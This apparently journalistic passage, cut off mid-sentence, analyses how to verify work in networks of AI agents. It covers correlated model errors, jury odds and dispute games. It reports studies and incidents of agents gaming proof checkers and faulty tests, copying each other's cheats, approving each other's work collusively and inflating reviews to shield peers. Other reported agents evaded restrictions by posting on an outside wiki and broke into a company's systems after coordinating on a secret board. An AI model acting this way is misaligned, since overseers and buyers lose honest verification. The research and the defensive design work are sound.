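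If every node can test an answer, the group needs only one member to find it. Nine agents that each have an independent 20% chance of finding a working attack on a program will find one 87% of the time, but a vote among them would nearly always miss it. Real models gain less because their failures overlap. On one set of mathematics problems, the best of Chen's 67 models solved 83.6%, while 94.8% were solved by at least one of them. A reliable test could close that gap, but it couldn't help with the 5.2% that no model solved.

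### Choosing and measuring diverse models

Requiring models from different companies is a poor way to ensure that their errors are independent. In Kohli's panel, the pairs with the most similar errors all combined models from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the most similar. Restricting the panel to the best judge from each family reduced it to 1.93 effective votes. Zinner grouped models by how they failed and found almost no match between these groups and the models' developers. Mueller's team tried six remedies for shared errors, including more varied models and instructions to resist conformity. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

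Adding people may help more. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) looked at 8,015 conference submissions, each with at least one human review and one apparently AI-written review. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the human scores ranked the accepted one higher about 82% of the time, the AI scores 71%, and all the scores combined 88%. The combined score has an advantage because it averages more reviews and because the conference had both kinds of review when it made its decisions. But the result is consistent with people and models making different mistakes.

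A network that wants diverse agents has to measure how they fail, using questions with known answers. Counting how often two agents agree isn't enough, because two accurate models will agree most of the time simply by being right. Suppose two models are each right on 90% of questions. If their errors are independent, they will both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so their results will match on 82%. A standard measure, on which Goel and colleagues built theirs, takes the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

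κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If the two models' results match on 91% of questions, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and taking the models' confidence into account. By this measure, they found that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models become more capable.

However, pairwise scores don't determine how a larger group will behave. Suppose three agents are each wrong on half of the questions, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter. In one arrangement, all three are wrong on one quarter of the questions, and a different agent is wrong alone on each of the other quarters. A majority vote is then right 75% of the time. In another, all three are right on one quarter, and a different pair is wrong on each of the others. The majority is then right only 25% of the time, even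 though the individual and pairwise scores are the same.

Chen proves a general version of this point and recommends directly measuring β, the rate at which all models fail on the same question. On the mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on 17 of 330, more than twice the rate predicted from pairwise correlations. A few of these may be grading errors, since the automatic grader can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. The estimate is also rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 8%. Because joint failures are rare, a network would need hundreds or thousands of test questions to measure their rate well.

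The format of a test also affects how often all the models fail together. Among 130 multiple-choice science questions, Chen found none that every model missed. When the models had to answer 79 of the science questions in their own words, they all missed the same ten. With a short list of options, some model in a large pool will usually pick the right one, if only by luck. A multiple-choice test would therefore make a panel of security reviewers look safer than it is, because a real review has no list of options.

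If the network paid agents for being different, a diversity score alone would give a high rating to an agent that answers at random, because its errors are almost unrelated to anyone else's. The network would have to reward accuracy and independence together, and keep the test questions secret from the agents' owners.

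## When agents collude or copy each other's cheating

The proofs behind voting protocols treat all the dishonest members of a group as one attacker, so a group of ten can tolerate three liars even if they plan everything together. But the proofs don't cover the possibility that an honest member might turn dishonest because of what it sees the others do. That is reasonable for ordinary software, which runs the same code whatever the other members do. A language model chooses what to do each time based partly on the text in its context, and in a group much of that text comes from other agents.

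### A cheat in the shared library

Google DeepMind ran into this problem in a study of collaboration published in September 2026. According to Clark's *Import AI 472* (2026), the researchers gave 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in a formal language that software can check. The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library, to which the system added every proof that passed. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that the system would detect any attempt and give it no credit.

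The agents honestly solved 37 of the problems in just under an hour. Then one of them discovered a flaw in the proof checker. Its fraudulent proofs entered the library like any others, and agents that studied the library to improve their technique learned the cheat. Within 27 minutes, the group had falsely passed the remaining 34 problems off as solved.

Only 14 of the 100 agents cheated. Nine ignored the rules outright, and five hesitated before joining in. Another 24 refused and tried to stop the cheating, while 62 never noticed it. The honest majority of 86% was larger than any of the usual consensus protocols needs, yet 34 of the 71 accepted proofs (48%) were fraudulent. The majority made no difference because the agents had no vote on which proofs to accept. Acceptance depended only on the checker, and each problem closed as soon as one proof passed, so the fastest agents claimed the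 remaining problems.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* quotes one of the five converts, which concluded that the warning "now appears to be a bluff", since other agents had cheated without consequences. Honesty had also become a disadvantage, because a cheat could claim a problem while an honest agent was still working on it. Eyal and Sirer feared that Bitcoin miners might similarly join a selfish group because its members earn more.

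One whistleblower audited the library, told three other agents what it had found and stopped working in protest. Another confirmed that the flaw worked, declined to use it, posted a public warning and quit. Several proposed repairs. They sent their complaints to a feedback address that nobody read until the run was over, and they could not remove a proof or suspend an agent. Making the library private would not clearly have helped, since the whistleblowers discovered the fraud by reading it.

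### What makes an agent copy a cheat

The DeepMind agents could see all at once that a cheat existed, how it worked and that it had succeeded. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, separated these influences in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. Most of the agents ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. The study counted agents as cheating if they made the faulty test pass.

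When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, with each entry labelled as accepted or rejected. If the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

If these rates applied to a panel of nine agents that otherwise acted independently, a majority of five or more would cheat in about one in 6,000 panels at 7% and in almost every panel at 94%. A single entry in a shared file could therefore make a cheating majority almost certain, even with the same nine agents, training and instructions.

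The official label had a strong effect. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, but only 68% did so when they were also told that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the offender. When agents were told that the system accepts code that passes the tests, 30 of 68 cheated before anyone had set an example, compared with 4 of 68 who weren't told.

Rejection didn't stop the copying either. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. They probably learned the method from the record. Every correct solution failed the faulty test, so the cheat was the only example of code that passed. A Bitcoin node discards an invalid block, but if a public ledger kept rejected work for transparency, agents would continue to learn from it how to cheat. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats would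 stop the spread.

Warnings worked better before the system had accepted the cheat. When an honest agent posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of its teammates still copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one already accepted into the record. This is a difficulty for a consensus protocol, which is designed to reach a decision promptly and keep it.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. Cheating among the rest rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the planted honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Across all the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

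Cheating didn't always carry over to the next problem. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. But in an experiment where agents solved two problems in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had not.

An honest agent could only fail these tasks or give up, so the temptation to cheat was strong. Even so, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. The choice of model clearly matters, although a good record in one setting may not hold in another.

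### When cheating spreads and when it dies out

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models in a way that led them to cheat on programming tasks, then gave those models' work to other agents as examples. With ten examples, one type of cheat turned up in 85% of Claude Opus 4.7's submissions and in fewer than 1% of GPT-5.5's. But when GPT-5.5 failed without cheating and was allowed to try again, it adopted the cheat in about a quarter of cases.

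Hu and colleagues also worked out when a rare cheat becomes common. Suppose each new agent studies *k* accepted solutions before writing its own. Let θ be the chance that it copies a cheat if exactly one of the *k* is a cheat, and let *u* be its chance of solving the problem honestly if none are. As long as cheats are rare, their share of the accepted work changes in each generation by the factor

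R = k · θ / u

With five examples and a 10% chance of copying, agents that solve 80% of problems honestly have an R of 0.625, so the cheat dies out. If they solve only 25%, R is 2 and the share of cheats doubles each time. The cheat spreads more easily on hard problems because there are fewer honest successes to dilute it. This may partly explain why it spread so quickly in DeepMind's library, where the 34 remaining problems were the ones nobody had yet solved honestly. It is also a bad sign for agents that verify each other, because buyers will want a second opinion most often on hard questions.

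A group can still filter out cheats if at least one member finds an honest solution. When Hu and colleagues asked an untainted agent to combine four submissions into a final one, cheats hardly ever survived if at least one honest submission had passed the tests, but sometimes survived if none had. Separate verifier agents also blocked most cheats, but they rejected some genuine solutions. Most verifiers let more cheats through when they knew that the code had passed the automatic tests. An agent that provides a second check should therefore judge the work before it sees the result of the first.

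### Agents that approve each other's work

Two agents that check each other have a further incentive to cheat, because each can make the other's task easier. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied pairs of agents that reviewed each other's analysis of short programs. The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log of how the partner had done it. The logs ran to thousands of characters, but messages could hold only 200, so rejecting was the only verdict that obeyed the rules. Yet the agents earned points for judging correctly whether the work was right, which usually meant accepting it.

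Agents that never received points never approved each other's work. When points were offered, many pairs gradually began approving each other, and they often continued after Cahyono told them the points had stopped. Pairs running GPT-6 Luna still approved each other in 56% of later episodes, compared with 97% for pairs running a Gemini model and 100% for pairs running a DeepSeek model.

Deducting ten points for each improper approval had no significant effect while the reward was still in place, which is discouraging for networks that hope to deter collusion by slashing deposits. However, the agents saw only a lower score, without an explanation. When a message named the violation, mutual approval between the GPT-6 Luna agents fell to 19%, but it stayed above 80% for the other two models.

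Replacing one offender wasn't enough either. With the reward still in place, Gemini pairs that kept one experienced member returned to mutual approval within five episodes in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15 when both members were new. If a network expels only one of two colluding agents, the other may therefore soon get the replacement to collude.

"Collusion" is a harsh word for some of this behaviour. Under the message limit, no agent could follow the rule and still approve anything, so accepting a good summary was a sensible compromise. When Cahyono lifted the limit and planted faulty work, agents with a history of mutual approval went back to reading the logs and accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces. For designers of agent networks, making this check practical looks more promising than fining agents for skipping it.

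Agents may also protect each other without exchanging favours. In April 2026, researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz published tests of seven models. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* reports that an agent supervising another may inflate its review if a bad one could get the other agent shut down. Some critics attribute the results to the experiment's setup, according to Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026).

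### Secret messages and false friends

A network could try to prevent collusion by keeping agents apart while they judge, but this is difficult. Clark describes a group of OpenAI's agents whose task allowed them to look things up online but not to post. They still left 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, sharing answers and tips for getting around their restrictions. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that in another OpenAI test, thousands of agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret board before breaking into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

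Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, notes that some agents in the Hugging Face incident justified continuing because their peers were doing it. Anderson is cautious about how much the agents influenced each other, because they probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring and was using models that refused fewer requests. But the incident shows that an operator can't assume its agents are independent just because it gave them no way to communicate.

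Cahyono cites research in which models from the same family tended to coordinate on the same choice even when they couldn't communicate. Agents may also form alliances based on model-family labels. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) includes a transcript from a game in which agents could vote each other out. The experimenters had told one GPT model that it was a Gemma model, and it canvassed for the eight votes it needed to remove a member of the GPT family. A single transcript can't show how common this is, but it suggests that a coalition could recruit honest agents with a false label.

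### Juries with the power to expel

In DeepMind's follow-up paper, "AI Agents Can Self-Govern", published on 4 December 2026, researchers gave agents the powers the whistleblowers had lacked. They ran more than 200 simulations under 37 conditions, again with 100 agents and 71 conjectures, according to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries*. Most of the agents used versions of Gemini 4.

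Fraudulent proofs made up 44% to 50% of the total when agents lacked the new powers, much as in the September run. When agents had these powers, the groups withdrew every fraudulent proof and expelled every offender without punishing an honest agent, even though nobody had specifically told the agents to watch each other.

The system broke down when dishonest agents coordinated. A coalition of about half the group could take over the peer juries that decided on sanctions, and then used them to expel honest agents. Independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted collusion better.

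A limit near one half is expected. *RoPoLL* (2026), a paper on combining the scores of several AI judges, explains that once corrupt judges are in the majority, no method can recover the right score without further knowledge about them, because they can behave exactly as honest judges would if the right score were different. Such knowledge helps. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) tests a method that gives negative weight to panel members it identifies as untrustworthy. In one run with two liars on a panel of three, the method found the right answer to 57 general-knowledge questions that another way of combining the answers got wrong. In one example, the two liars also persuaded the honest member to drop its correct answer, so an ordinary vote would have looked unanimous.

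DeepMind's juries dealt with formal proofs, which gave them better evidence than any judge's reputation. Once somebody has found the flaw in the checker, software can test every proof for it, so an honest agent doesn't need a jury to tell it which are fraudulent. In a design closer to Bitcoin's, each agent would run the repaired check and ignore proofs that failed, whatever the majority said, and the jury would decide only on the punishment.

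The perfect record without a coalition is therefore a best case. It shows that agents will report and punish fraud they can all confirm, as the September whistleblowers had already suggested. A jury deciding whether a security review was careless would have no comparable way to confirm its verdict. Even without bad intent, it could convict an honest reviewer or clear a dishonest one, and the mistake would be hard to prove.

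Agents aren't always so ready to expel each other. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, had agents govern a simulated fishery that sometimes couldn't feed them all. They voted for the same exile law 8% of the time when a preview named someone who would be removed immediately, and 55% of the time when it put off the removal until a future crisis. These agents faced exile because food was short, not because they had cheated, so the comparison is loose, but the result suggests that the wording of a charge could sway a jury of agents.

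### The odds for a jury drawn by lot

Suppose a network draws nine jurors at random from 100 agents, *D* of whom belong to a dishonest coalition. The chance of getting exactly *k* dishonest jurors is

C(D, k) · C(100 − D, 9 − k) / C(100, 9)

The numerator counts the juries with *k* coalition members and the rest honest agents, and the denominator counts all possible juries. Under simple majority rule, the coalition controls the verdict if it has at least five jurors, so its chance of control is the sum of this fraction for *k* from 5 to 9. With 30 dishonest agents, about 168.5 billion of the 1.902 trillion possible juries, or 8.9%, have a dishonest majority.

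| Dishonest agents out of 100 | At least 5 of 9 jurors | At least 7 of 9 | At least 3 of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8.9% | 0.28% | 54% |
| 40 | 25.8% | 2.0% | 78% |
| 50 | 50.0% | 8.0% | 92% |

An honest majority in the whole group therefore doesn't guarantee an honest majority on each jury. A coalition of 30 that brings ten separate charges has about a 60% chance of controlling at least one of the juries. Larger juries reduce the risk if the coalition is a minority. With 25 jurors, the same coalition's chance of controlling a given jury drops from 8.9% to 0.7%. A coalition of exactly half the group has a 50% chance of controlling a jury with an odd number of members, whatever its size.

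Requiring seven votes to convict protects honest agents well, as the third column of the table shows. But three dishonest jurors can then block any conviction, and even the coalition of 30 gets at least three seats more than half the time. Setting a quorum involves the same tradeoff.

The power to expel can also improve a coalition's odds over time. A coalition of 40 in a group of 100 controls about a quarter of the juries at first. If it brings false charges and honest juries dismiss them without penalizing the accuser, it will need fewer than 80 charges on average to remove 20 honest agents. It then has 40 of the remaining 80 members and wins half of its cases. A majority in Bitcoin can ignore other miners' blocks but can't expel those miners from the network.

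Expelling anyone who brings a false charge would put the coalition of 40 at a disadvantage, since it would at first lose about three members for each honest agent it removed. But an honest whistleblower with a reasonable suspicion but weak evidence would then be wise to keep quiet.

### When the coalition can influence the draw

All of these figures assume that jurors are drawn at random from the whole network. If the accuser may choose the jury, a coalition needs only five allies, however large the network is. If jurors volunteer, its members need only volunteer more readily than the honest agents. For example, if all 30 members of a coalition offer to serve but only 21 of the 70 honest agents do, because the rest are busy, the coalition's chance of controlling the jury rises from 8.9% to 73%. Turnout that low is plausible, given that 62 of DeepMind's 100 agents didn't notice the cheating.

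A coalition that can reject an unfavourable draw and ask for another can eventually control a jury without relying on volunteers. With 30 members, this takes about eleven draws on average. The draw must therefore use random numbers that no party can predict, influence or discard. It must also be from a list of separate owners, or one owner could fill the jury with multiple identities (a Sybil attack).

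Small panels are especially vulnerable to collusion. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposed system of government for agent economies, calculates the chance that three reviewers catch a manipulated result when some of them are colluding. If each honest reviewer spots the manipulation with probability *p*, the chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup> with one colluder and zero with two. When *p* is 60%, adding the second colluder lowers the chance from 84% to zero. The 84% figure is optimistic because it assumes that one honest reviewer who spots the problem can convince the other. If they vote separately, both have to spot it to outvote the colluder, and the chance is 36%.

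Another approach keeps agents from judging cases in which their owner has an interest. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) divided ten agents among three simulated organisations, one of which cheated. The cheating organisation let its four agents break the rules, deleted their offences from its log and regularly filed false reports against the others. Under the proposed design, no organisation ruled on its own agents or confirmed its own accusations. When the cheating organisation accused another, the honest organisation that had not been accused investigated. The cheating organisation was ready to lie in both roles but never got the chance. This worked because only one of the three was dishonest. If two had cheated together, each could have cleared the other's agents and confirmed the other's false reports.

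## Checking a computation by running it again

An execution claim can be checked without a panel of judges. If a seller says that a certain model produced a security review, anyone with the same model and input can run it again and compare the results. Bitcoin's full nodes check payments in much the same way, each repeating the work for itself. Repeating the work of a large model takes a lot of computation, but cryptographers have a method for settling which of two parties computed correctly while repeating almost none of it.

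### The cost of repeating everything

If *k* checkers each repeat a computation, the total cost is *k* + 1 times the original. A review that costs 50 cents to generate comes to $5 with nine checkers and about $500 with a thousand. So much repetition is practical in Bitcoin because each check is quick.

Ethereum's nodes do more work because users can store programs, known as smart contracts, on the ledger, and every node runs every step of every program. This repetition limits how much work the network can take on, and *Arbitrum* (Kalodner, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2018) describes a system designed to avoid it. Neural networks far exceed that limit. *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) notes that multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices of whole numbers in a smart contract would use more than 3 billion units of "gas", Ethereum's measure of computing work. That is much more than fits in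 a block, and a language model multiplies large matrices for every word it writes.

Rerunning a computation also doesn't show which agent to believe when the results differ. Having the checkers vote would again require an honest majority.

### How a referee finds one wrong step

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013), in *Refereed delegation of computation*, showed how a client with little computing power can give the same task to several servers and always identify the correct answer, even if only one of them is honest. The method relies on a program running as a sequence of small steps. If two servers start from the same state (the same contents of memory) and finish with different results, there must be a first step where they diverged.

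Suppose a seller and a checker disagree about a computation of 2<sup>40</sup> steps, or about 1.1 trillion. They play a dispute game:

1. Each party commits to its trace, the full sequence of states it passed through, by publishing a short hash that covers all of them.
2. The referee asks both parties for the state at the midpoint, after 2<sup>39</sup> steps, with proof that it belongs to the trace they committed to.
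3. If the midpoint states match, the parties diverged later, so the game continues with the second half. If the states differ, it continues with the first half.
4. Each round halves the disputed stretch. After 40 rounds a single step is left, and the parties agree on the state before it but not on the state after it.
5. The referee runs that step and sees who is wrong.

A liar gets caught no matter which midpoint states it reports. In every round, both parties agree on the state at the start of the disputed stretch and disagree on the state at its end. The honest party's states are all correct, so the liar's version of the final step must start from a correct state and end in an incorrect one. A party that stops replying loses when its time runs out.

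Doubling the length of the computation adds only one round. The parties can also finish in fewer rounds by comparing several points at once. With 15 checkpoints per round, which divide the stretch into 16 parts, narrowing 2<sup>40</sup> steps down to one takes ten rounds.

A single state may fill gigabytes, so the parties exchange hashes arranged in a *Merkle tree*. Each party cuts the data into small pieces, hashes each piece, then hashes those hashes in pairs and repeats until one hash, the root, remains. Changing any piece changes the root. To prove that a piece belongs under a given root, a party reveals only one hash for each level of the tree. Conway and colleagues' system divides 4 gigabytes of memory into 32-byte pieces, which gives a tree with 27 levels, so a proof about any piece needs 27 hashes, less than a kilobyte.

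### One honest checker instead of a majority

Conway and colleagues compare the two assumptions with an example in which each of ten checkers has a 50% chance of being dishonest. The chance that at least one is honest is 99.9%, but the chance that most are honest is only 38%. These figures assume the checkers are independent. If one owner runs all ten, the chance that at least one is honest falls to 50%. An honest checker also helps only if it does the checking, which takes money and effort.

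Fake identities do much less harm here than in a vote. A thousand dishonest checkers can't outvote one honest party, because the referee decides by running a step of the computation rather than counting votes. They can still delay the result by starting one false dispute after another. Conway and colleagues calculate that with *m* checkers, there can be at most *m* − 1 disputes in a row before the result becomes final. Whoever starts a false dispute loses a deposit.

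The game also produces the evidence that slashing requires, since anyone can rerun the final step and confirm which party was wrong.

### Who acts as referee

In *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), the buyer can act as referee. This works if the buyer only wants to know which result to use. If the verdict also decides whether the seller gets paid, the seller has good reason to object.

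A smart contract can take over the job, since neither party controls it. According to Allen and colleagues, the parties first tell the contract which model and data source they will use, and lock up deposits. One of them later submits a result, which becomes final if nobody disputes it within a set period. If somebody does, the contract runs the dispute game, and every node of the blockchain executes the one remaining step.

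The referee is then a short program, but it still depends on the blockchain's own consensus. Nodes have to agree on which messages arrived before the deadline, and if a majority ignored the honest checker until the deadline passed, a false result would become final. Conway and colleagues assume that this won't happen and that all parties can get the data they need. The contract's code also has to be correct. An honest majority is therefore still necessary, but only to enforce deadlines and run one step of the computation, not to judge an AI model's output.

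Larin and colleagues say the dispute period is usually seven days. A longer period gives an honest checker more chances to get a message through, but a firm that wants to release its software tomorrow can't wait a week to find out which model reviewed it.

### From processor steps to neural networks

Blockchain systems such as Arbitrum and Optimism already use dispute games for ordinary transactions. Their contracts simulate a simple processor, called a virtual machine, and the disputed step is a single instruction. Running a neural network this way is orders of magnitude slower than running it normally, because the virtual machine can't use graphics chips.

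*Agatha* (2021) avoids most of this overhead by treating a neural network as a graph of large operations, such as matrix multiplications. A first dispute game finds the operation where the parties' results diverged, and the parties can run this game at full speed on their normal hardware. A second game then narrows the dispute to a single basic calculation within that operation. A neural network usually performs billions of these basic calculations, so playing the whole game at that level would be far too slow.

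opML also plays in two stages but uses a virtual machine for the second. The parties commit to a Merkle root of the machine's state, which includes the program, the input and the model, and the contract executes one instruction. The virtual machine can hold only 4 gigabytes, while a language model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 26, so it fetches each piece of the model only when it needs it. Conway and colleagues ran a model of that size on an ordinary PC with 32 gigabytes of memory and no graphics chip. They expect the first stage to run tens or even hundreds of times faster on graphics chips than in the virtual machine, but they report no benchmarks.

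opML's virtual machine has to update the Merkle tree every time a program writes to memory. Mirkin, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed another protocol, Arbigraph, to avoid this. Its participants commit to one graph that describes the program and another that records how it ran, so the time to access memory doesn't grow with the size of the memory. Arbigraph also allows many calculations to run in parallel. In tests on matrix multiplication and language models, the resulting speedup grew in proportion to the size of the matrices. Mirkin and colleagues deployed the protocol on the Avalanche blockchain.

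Verde can check a model's training as well as its ordinary use. Training takes many steps, each of which adjusts all the model's weights, so the first stage finds the training step where two providers diverged. The providers save only some checkpoints, then rerun the disputed stretch to produce more closely spaced ones. With 20 checkpoints at each level, they rerun less than 6% of the training. With 100, they rerun about 1%, but for a model with 8 billion parameters the saved checkpoints take up several terabytes instead of a few hundred gigabytes.

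The second stage finds the first operation on which the providers differ. The providers have committed to each operation's place in the graph and to hashes of its inputs and outputs. If they disagree about the graph, the referee compares it with the model the client specified. If they disagree about an input, the referee can trace it to an earlier output or a saved checkpoint that both sides have accepted. The referee has to run the operation only if they disagree about an output, and this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. A buyer with a modest computer can manage that, but Allen and colleagues point out that a large matrix multiplication is still too much for a smart contract.

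### Why honest runs differ

All these games assume that two honest parties get exactly the same result, but on graphics chips they often don't. Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions.

In the common 32-bit floating-point format, the sum of 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1 depends on the order of addition. Adding the first two gives 0, and adding 1 then gives 1. If the computer starts with the last two, the exact answer is −99,999,999, but the format can represent only every eighth whole number in that range, so the computer rounds the answer to −100,000,000. Adding the first number then gives 0.

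(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 0

A graphics chip splits a long sum among many small processors and combines their partial results. Chips with different designs split the sum differently, so rounding makes their results differ slightly. This seldom matters for one sum, but a language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or part of a word. If two tokens have almost the same score, a rounding difference can change which one the model chooses. The model then continues from different text, and the two answers diverge further.

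Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). They sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times, with the setting that always picks the highest-scoring token, and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

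The answers differed mainly because a server processes several people's requests together, and the size of the group affects the order in which it adds numbers. After He and colleagues rewrote the relevant operations so that group size made no difference, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, their version took about 60% longer than the standard software.

A checker who compared hashes of the answers would therefore accuse many honest sellers. Designers of dispute games can either force every machine to calculate identically or accept results that are close enough.

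### Making every machine calculate identically

opML takes the first approach by using whole-number arithmetic or by performing floating-point calculations in software. Whole-number arithmetic usually costs a little accuracy, so the checkers confirm the output of a slightly modified model.

Arun and colleagues keep ordinary floating-point numbers but fix the order of the additions. In a matrix multiplication, each entry of the result is a separate sum. Their library, RepOps, lets a chip work on many entries at once but adds the terms of each entry in a fixed order, so different models of graphics chip produce the same result down to the last bit.

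Running a model this way is much slower. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters took 58% longer on an A100, a data-centre chip, and 218% longer on the smaller T4. A version with 8 billion parameters took 98% longer on an A100 with more memory. If a buyer hires two providers and both run the 8-billion-parameter model this way, together they use about four times the computing time of one ordinary run. By contrast, Arun and colleagues say succinct proofs require at least 10,000 times as much computation as the task being proved.

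RepOps also supports only 32-bit arithmetic, although providers commonly use shorter numbers to save memory, and it works only when the whole model runs on a single chip. The largest models need many chips, and reproducing their results would also require a fixed way of combining the chips' outputs.

### Accepting results that are close enough

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) lets sellers use their normal hardware and software and allows for small differences in the results. The owner of the model commits to its weights, its graph of operations and a tolerance for each operation. A checker reruns the model, and if the results differ by more than the tolerance, the two parties play a dispute game to find the first operation that exceeds its tolerance.

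One way to set a tolerance is to calculate how much rounding could possibly matter. When a computer adds *n* numbers one after another, the error is at most

γ · (|x<sub>1</sub>| + … + |x<sub>n</sub>|), where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u)

Here *u* is the largest relative error from rounding once, which is 2<sup>−24</sup> for 32-bit numbers. For 4,096 numbers, γ is about 0.00024, assuming that every rounding error pushes in the same direction. If the errors are independent and average out to zero, γ can be about 16 times smaller, and the limit still holds with a probability of at least 99.93%.

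Yao and colleagues ran models on four types of graphics chip with 50 sample inputs, recorded the largest differences they saw for each operation, and tripled them to set tolerances with a margin. For language models, the observed differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits. In a test with 1,000 inputs, the tolerances never led to a dispute against an honest seller.

The software settings that TAO requires added 0.3% to a seller's running time on a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters. In a dispute, the checker does 0.39 to 1.24 times as much computation as one normal pass through the model. If each round halves the graph, a dispute over the Qwen3 model lasts 13 rounds. On BERT-large, a smaller language model, splitting the graph into 12 or more parts per round cut the number of rounds from about 11 to about three.

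TAO's weak point is the final decision. Any referee can apply the theoretical limits, but if the disputed result falls within them, a small committee decides. Each member reruns the operation, compares the result with the measured tolerances and votes. This tighter test therefore depends on an honest majority, which dispute games were meant to avoid, although the committee votes on the result of one operation and not on the quality of an answer. New chips and software may also round differently from those Yao and colleagues measured, so someone has to keep updating the tolerances.

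### What a cheat can hide within the tolerance

A dishonest seller could make many small changes inside the model, each within its tolerance, that together change the result. Yao and colleagues tried this attack on their own system, with full knowledge of the model and the tolerances. They used an optimisation method to push the model towards a token or category of their choice. The table shows how often they succeeded. Where it gives a range, the rate depended on how far the target was from being the top choice in an honest run.

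| Model | Worst-case limits | Probabilistic limits | Measured tolerances |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (text classification) | 14.6–58.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B (next token) | 6.4–12.6% | 0.6–2.4% | 0% |
| ResNet-152 (image classification) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even tripling the measured tolerances again didn't let any attack through. This is encouraging, but the result covers only one method of attack, and the attacks on the language model tried to change only a single token. A security review contains hundreds of tokens, and an attacker can choose the most vulnerable one.

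Near ties are the easiest place to cheat because a dishonest seller doesn't have to change anything measurable. When two tokens have almost the same score, honest machines may pick either, so the seller can pick the one it prefers. This made little difference when the choice was between "Queens" and "New York City" as Feynman's birthplace, but in a security review it might be between "safe" and "unsafe". Yao and colleagues suggest committing in advance to a rule for breaking ties, which takes the choice away from the seller. Honest machines may still disagree, though, about whether two scores are close enough to count as a tie.

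Exact arithmetic leaves no margin for small differences between results, and the referee can settle a dispute without a committee. It is probably worth the extra computing when a payment depends on one word of a review. Tolerances make more sense for catching a seller who substitutes a cheaper model, since Yao and colleagues note that such substitutions usually fall far outside even the theoretical limits.

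### Fingerprints and spot checks

An auditor who only wants to catch substituted models may not need a dispute game. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the seller saves a fingerprint of the largest activations in the model's last layer. Activations are the intermediate numbers a model calculates while producing an answer. The fingerprint takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The auditor runs the finished text through the same model and checks whether the resulting activations are close enough to the fingerprint. This is much faster than generating the text, because a model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once but has to generate new ones one at a time.

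In Ong and colleagues' tests, the method detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, and raised no false alarms, even when the auditor used a different type of chip. But a matching fingerprint shows only that the promised model processed the text. A seller could have a cheap model write the review and then run the promised model on it to get a matching fingerprint.

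*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) also checks which tokens the model chose. Models usually choose each token partly at random, using a random-number generator that starts from a number called a seed. An auditor that knows the seed can work out which token the promised model should have chosen each time. Rounding causes occasional mismatches, but a different model or a careless shortcut causes more than rounding would explain. After 300 tokens, the method could tell models compressed to 4-bit precision from uncompressed ones with a score above 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A related method that uses activation fingerprints reached the same score after two tokens.

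Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, spare the auditor from running the model. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, and the activation of neuron *j* depends on the neurons that feed into it:

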